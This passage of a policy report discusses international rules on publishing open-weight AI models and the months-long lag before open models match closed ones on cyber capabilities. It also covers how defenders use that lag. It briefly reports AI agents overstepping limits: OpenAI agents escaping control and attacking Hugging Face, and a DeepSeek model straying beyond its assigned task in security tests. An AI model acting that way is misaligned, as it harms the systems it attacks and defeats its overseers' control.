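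Members could also reward developers that follow the rules. Hedlin suggests that the American government promise in advance to pay for open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety. A similar joint fund would give developers a reason to fix a model that fails and submit it again.

Breaches would be easy to notice because a developer cannot publish weights in secret, as it could if it were only using a closed model internally. Identifying who was responsible might be harder. A file posted from an anonymous account could come from the developer, a dissatisfied employee or a thief, and a government that had approved the upload could claim that the weights were stolen. The agreement could weaken that excuse by making each state responsible for securing models that fail safety testing.

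No penalty could undo the release of a model's weights, so members would have to agree on penalties beforehand and make them severe enough to deter violations. They could exclude the developer from their markets, suspend chip licences or end cooperation on safety research. They would also need to be willing to impose these penalties on a large trading partner.

### Why nuclear inspection is a limited guide

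Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure a country's nuclear material, seal its stores and check whether any is missing. They treat eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount at which they can no longer rule out a bomb. These checks work because removing plutonium from a store leaves less inside it.

An inspector who finds the weights of Kimi K3 on a sealed server can use a hash to confirm exactly which model is there, but cannot tell whether other copies exist. Copying the weights leaves the original intact, and a copy would fit on a portable hard drive. Chips are easier to count, although most methods of checking what they run are still proposals.

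Withdrawal could also have consequences sooner than under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country can leave that treaty on three months' notice but still has to build its weapons, while a country that left an agreement on weights could publish a stored model the same day. Members might therefore ask that a developer's weights remain subject to the rules for some years after its government withdraws, though they would struggle to enforce this.

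### Certifying countries or restricting development

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions instead of individual companies or models. Governments would regulate their own developers, and the organisation would check whether each government's rules and enforcement met a common standard. Members could refuse goods made with AI from uncertified countries and stop exporting advanced chips to them. The proposal draws on existing bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

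For open release, a country would earn its certificate by showing that it could stop its developers from publishing a model that had failed safety testing. One advantage of this approach for open-weight models is that trade pressure would give the government a reason to act before a developer publishes the weights. Publishing them may bring the developer no income that a foreign government could cut off, but the developer's country still exports goods such as cars, electronics and clothing.

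Customs officers would find it hard to tell whether a factory had used a model from an uncertified country, especially if it had downloaded the weights and run them privately. The threat of refusing goods would work best against small economies that depend on exports. Refusing Chinese goods would be so expensive for most members that China would probably have to help found the system.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that believes superhuman AI could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The coalition would also monitor runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations, track AI chips and ban some kinds of research.

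A common estimate is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token. A model with as many active parameters as Kimi K3, about 104 billion, would therefore reach MIRI's limit after:

10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 1.6 trillion tokens

Moonshot trained its earlier Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the limit would rule out new models of this kind whether or not their developers planned to release them openly. The treaty would hardly need a separate rule on openly releasing frontier models, since nobody in the coalition could train one.

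MIRI's approach deals better with the outsider. If members stop training stronger models, the outsider has nothing new to steal or distil, and chip controls would slow its own training. But members would also give up the benefits of those models, and MIRI accepts that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. MIRI also warns that better training methods could weaken the treaty, because a developer might reach dangerous capabilities within the limit.

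An agreement limited to publication would burden members much less than MIRI's treaty and require less intrusive checks. It would not address closed models that escape their developer's control, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Trager and colleagues' certification system could include rules on both publication and closed models if its members agreed on them.

### Why states might refuse

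Countries without a leading developer often rely on open-weight models for independence. In June 2026, they saw how suddenly one American order could cut off Anthropic's closed models. They would reasonably ask why they should accept rules that push them back towards American or Chinese services. A high threshold would partly answer this objection, since developers could still publish most models. Members could also promise every country access through a service, on equal terms, to models that fail testing, but the provider could still break that promise.

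Loke and Casper write that Chinese policymakers value open-weight models partly because they reduce the effect of American chip controls. The United States would therefore be asking China to limit its open releases while restricting China's access to chips. It could offer more chips in return, but those would help Chinese developers train more capable models. Trump said after the Shenzhen meeting that he wanted to sell China only older chips, so such an exchange looks unlikely for now.

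Other governments may suspect that safety rules mainly protect the leading companies. Bessent gave them some reason to think so on 20 November, when he said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Governments would be less suspicious if closed models had to undergo the same tests, and if countries with no leading closed developer helped set the threshold. In a speech at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", which suggests that he might accept a bargain with China more readily than an organisation with many members.

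Secrecy could prevent agreement even between governments that want one. A state cannot recognise a test result it cannot examine, but sharing detailed results may reveal which attacks a state's defences cannot stop. Members could base the official result on a shared set of harmless tasks and also keep their own secret tests. If a model failed a member's secret test, that member could delay the model's release and ask for more testing, but could not block the release indefinitely without demonstrating the danger.

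Governments may also want to keep a highly capable model for their own intelligence services. An agreement on publication would let them do so, which would make it easier for the United States and China to sign. Foreign agencies would then have models that smaller states could neither inspect nor use for their own defence.

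## Preparing defences before open models catch up

Testing can also help when nobody is willing or able to stop a release. Closed models have usually gained dangerous capabilities before open-weight ones, so tests of the best closed models show what people may soon be able to download. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it, and defenders can use this time to prepare. They can do so without the cooperation of the developers who publish weights, but the lag must be long enough for them to finish the work.

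### How long the lag is

Researchers measure the lag by taking an open-weight model's test score and finding the first closed model that scored as high. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, did this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. They found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. The score gap was similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the lag at three months, according to its publication list, *Open-weight models*.

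*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AISI in July 2026, gives the most detailed estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities, at four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a longer lag, of six to ten months, for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than a seven-month-old model that had never been at the frontier, so the four-to-seven-month range understates its lag on long attacks.

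AISI warns that its results do not cover other capabilities, so a government planning for biological risks cannot assume that it also has four to seven months to prepare. The results also do not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Newer estimates appear to disagree partly because they count from different dates. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In September, NIST had put the same model about four months behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe Epoch's six-to-seven-month figure as counting back from October. Z.AI had published the weights seven weeks before that estimate appeared, so if the description is exact, the lag at release was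 about five months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a general index from Artificial Analysis to measure the lag both at release and afterwards. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. Defenders should plan around the lag at release, because their time to prepare ends when the weights are published.

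| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January, general index | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber tests | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, general capabilities | 6 months |
| Lee and Barry, October | GLM-5.3, cyber index | 6 to 7 months, probably counted from October |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 64 days at release |

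### Why the practical lag may differ

Public tests may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are, because developers can train towards tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones, so a measured lag of four months on public tests could really be nearly eight. But the gap on private tests may be overstated, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, some of which degrade the models' performance.

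The lag also depends on the user's hardware. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports on a September study by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox. The study estimated the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. However, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of a general index, and the best for a single graphics card scored 23 points below. Someone with one card therefore has to wait longer, but perhaps not very long, since Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year.

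Low prices help attackers who use open-weight models. AISI paid about $85 per attempt at a long network attack with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and estimated the cost at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus, and may need only a single success.

A lag in months also does not measure how much more the newest closed models can do. Lyptus Research estimated that open models trail by about 5.7 months and that the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete doubles in the same period, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The best open model would then manage tasks about half as long as the best closed one. The gap was wider on ExploitBench in July, when Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and the leading American models averaged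 76, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### How much can defenders do in that time?

Suppose a developer finishes a closed model and a government reviews it for 30 days, as the American framework allows. Counting a month as 30 days, the review takes up:

with a four-month lag: 30 ÷ 120 = 1/4 of the time

with a seven-month lag: 30 ÷ 210 = 1/7 of the time

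If the reviewers bring in software companies on the first day, repairs can start immediately, and defenders don't lose this time waiting for the review to finish.

The work then depends on how long people take to write and install fixes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches examined critical flaws that the US government had listed as already being exploited by attackers. It found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of these flaws once fixes were available, and that about 8 per cent were still unfixed after a year.

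The table assumes that defenders find a flaw on the day the review ends and that the maker uses all 90 days.

| Step | Day | If an equal open model arrives on day 120 | If it arrives on day 210 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review ends and defenders find the flaw | 30 | 90 days left | 180 days left |
| Maker releases a fix | 120 | No time left | 90 days left |
| Half of organisations have installed it | 175 | 55 days late | 35 days left |

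With a four-month lag, most organisations would still be vulnerable when the open-weight model arrived. Starting preparations during the review would save up to 30 days, and a fast software maker could save more. Installation is harder to speed up because thousands of separate organisations have to act.

Biological defences take much longer to organise. The US government first published voluntary guidance on screening DNA orders for parts of dangerous viruses in 2010. An executive order in October 2023 called for a stronger framework, which the White House issued in April 2024. Buyers with federal research money were due to be bound by it from April 2025, 18 months after the order. That is more than twice as long as even a seven-month lag between closed and open models. In May 2025 a new order told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.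 If work on screening began only after a test of a closed model showed the need for it, an open-weight model with similar capabilities would probably be released long before the rule took effect.

### What early access to Mythos produced

The largest attempt to use the lag began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws on its own. The company withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, through Project Glasswing. OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak.

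Mozilla has published some of the clearest results. Its engineers had already scanned nearly 6,000 files of Firefox's code with an earlier Claude model. They then found 271 flaws with Mythos Preview and fixed them in a single version of the browser, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined.

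Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and the engineers' improved methods for directing them and filtering out false reports. An organisation without that expertise would probably gain less from the same access. Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found every one of the flaws. It finds this hopeful because defenders might eventually find and fix most of the flaws in a well-maintained program.

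Other companies also found more flaws than usual. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, scanned more than 130 of its products and found 75 flaws, over seven times its usual monthly number, according to Yellow's *How Claude Mythos And GPT-5.5 Quietly Rewrote The Math On Cyber Defense*. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June, more than three times the monthly record before the Mythos announcement.

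A post reproduced in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian news article, summarises a study of 13 Glasswing firms that tried to separate the programme's effect from the general trend. The firms disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws than the researchers expected from the record of 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not join. The increase was about 40 per cent when the comparison group was 26 large firms outside China. The smaller figure is more convincing because those firms are more like the participants, but Anthropic chose the participants, so even this comparison may be biased. The number of disclosures also does not show whether attackers now find it harder to break in.

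The length of the head start depends on the test. By Z.AI's own figures, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, and its weights were public less than five months after Anthropic's announcement. Lee Klarich, Palo Alto Networks' technology chief, had estimated that defenders would have three to five months, which was about right by this measure.

### Fixes can help attackers

A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and anyone who hasn't installed it is still exposed. Turning a fix into a working attack used to require scarce experts. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox fixes to Mythos Preview, which built working attacks from eight of them. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, without seeing the source code.

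Open-weight models can now do some of this too. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published these fixes in its code but had not yet delivered them to users.

Defenders who use a closed model to find hundreds of flaws therefore create some danger for people who update late. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect those users. Software makers could also reduce the danger by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them and by installing updates automatically. The fixes are still worth making, because an attacker with a capable open-weight model could find the same flaws.

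### Why defenders also use open-weight models

Early access helps only the organisations that receive it. Hugging Face turned to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 during the July 2026 attack, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Hall attributed that choice to the safety restrictions on closed models. Philip Rathle, technology chief of the database company Neo4j, says in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* that Hugging Face could not get access to sufficiently capable frontier models. Both explanations could be true. Models on general sale often refuse to explain how malicious code works because the request looks much like one for help in using it, and developers reserve less restricted versions for approved customers. A victim has no time to apply for access during an attack. Developers could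 reduce this problem by approving hospitals, hosting platforms and other likely targets in advance.

Some security firms want open-weight models as a permanent alternative to closed ones. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, worry that export controls could cut off access to a closed model, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in June. They are more concerned about hidden restrictions, which make a model perform worse at security work without the user's knowledge. In their test, eight models looked for 15 flaws that the makers of a small web application had already fixed. They concluded that open-weight models were still slightly behind the best closed ones.

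DeepSeek V4.1 Flash detected 93 per cent of the flaws that the Israeli firm A Security planted in test applications, at a cost of $0.81 per confirmed flaw. The closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85 per flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. These figures leave out part of the cost of a full scan. DeepSeek's model also went outside its assigned task more often than the others, which could cause problems for a company testing live systems.

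Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that systems that stop one attack can also stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit, replies in The Next Web that hospitals cannot change their methods in a week, as ransomware gangs can. Delangue's argument works well for a company with its own security engineers, because the same model can search for flaws and help repair them. At a hospital, the main delay is installing the fix on equipment that doctors are using, and a better tool for finding flaws does not remove it.

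### Who benefits least from a warning

The known Glasswing participants are mostly large American firms. Their work still protects many other people, because a fix to Firefox or Windows reaches even a small business in Kenya with automatic updates switched on. But these fixes do not protect software that a local contractor wrote for a single hospital, or an old machine whose manufacturer has stopped issuing updates.

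Small organisations may also struggle with the number of fixes. When companies disclose three times as many serious flaws in a month, a large bank can hire people to handle them, but a town council with one technician has to leave some unfixed. The best defensive tools may also become more expensive. The personal blog post *a year to fix security* praises Glasswing and Daybreak for finding flaws before open-weight models could, but calls it unfortunate that both became commercial products after their initial funding.

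Governments could pay for small organisations and poorer countries to use these tools, and for people to install the fixes. Open-weight models can help where a closed service is too expensive or unavailable. Hedlin notes that Chinese open-weight models are already spreading outside China and the United States, which gives a cheap tool to local criminals as well as local defenders.

### If an open-weight model gets there first

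This approach gives no warning if an open-weight model is the first to reach a dangerous capability. Open-weight models have not led in general capability, but they have already led on some individual tests. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on CyberGym. The two Chinese models in A Security's test matched or beat all five closed models, although the firm tested no Anthropic models.

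The evaluation firm Vals compared DeepSeek's model with OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak on two simulated company networks. The OpenAI model achieved about 81 per cent of the objectives and DeepSeek's 73 per cent, according to Mediafax. The gap was larger on the harder network, where OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's achieved 21.

The Mozilla study suggests that the warning could disappear fairly soon. It estimates that the length of task open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued:

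current gap = 4.4 ÷ 5.5 = 0.8 doublings

gap closed each month = 1/3.9 − 1/5.5 ≈ 0.075 doublings

time until they are equal = 0.8 ÷ 0.075 ≈ 11 months

On these assumptions, open-weight models would catch up in about August 2027. This forecast is weak because small errors in either rate would change the date considerably. Tom's Hardware also notes that Mozilla advocates for open models and that its technology chief called the report partly advocacy. Epoch's general estimate of the lag rose slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, but a government that relies on a lag of several months should still keep measuring it separately for each dangerous capability.

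The government should also pay for some defences before any test shows that they are needed. Tse and colleagues consider societal resilience when deciding on a release, but the government can also make building it a separate policy. It should start with the defences that take longest to put in place: screening DNA orders, monitoring for new diseases, and replacing hospital equipment that no longer receives updates. It can then use test results to decide which work to speed up. When an institute finds a new dangerous capability in a closed model, it could publish the earliest date by which it expects an open-weight equivalent, and the government could make a named agency responsible for having defences ready by then.

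According to AISI, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre already encourages organisations to put basic protections against cyberattacks in place and use AI in their defence. Organisations can take many of these measures without predicting which model an attacker will use. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records and has practised restoring them can recover from a ransomware attack even if it received no warning.
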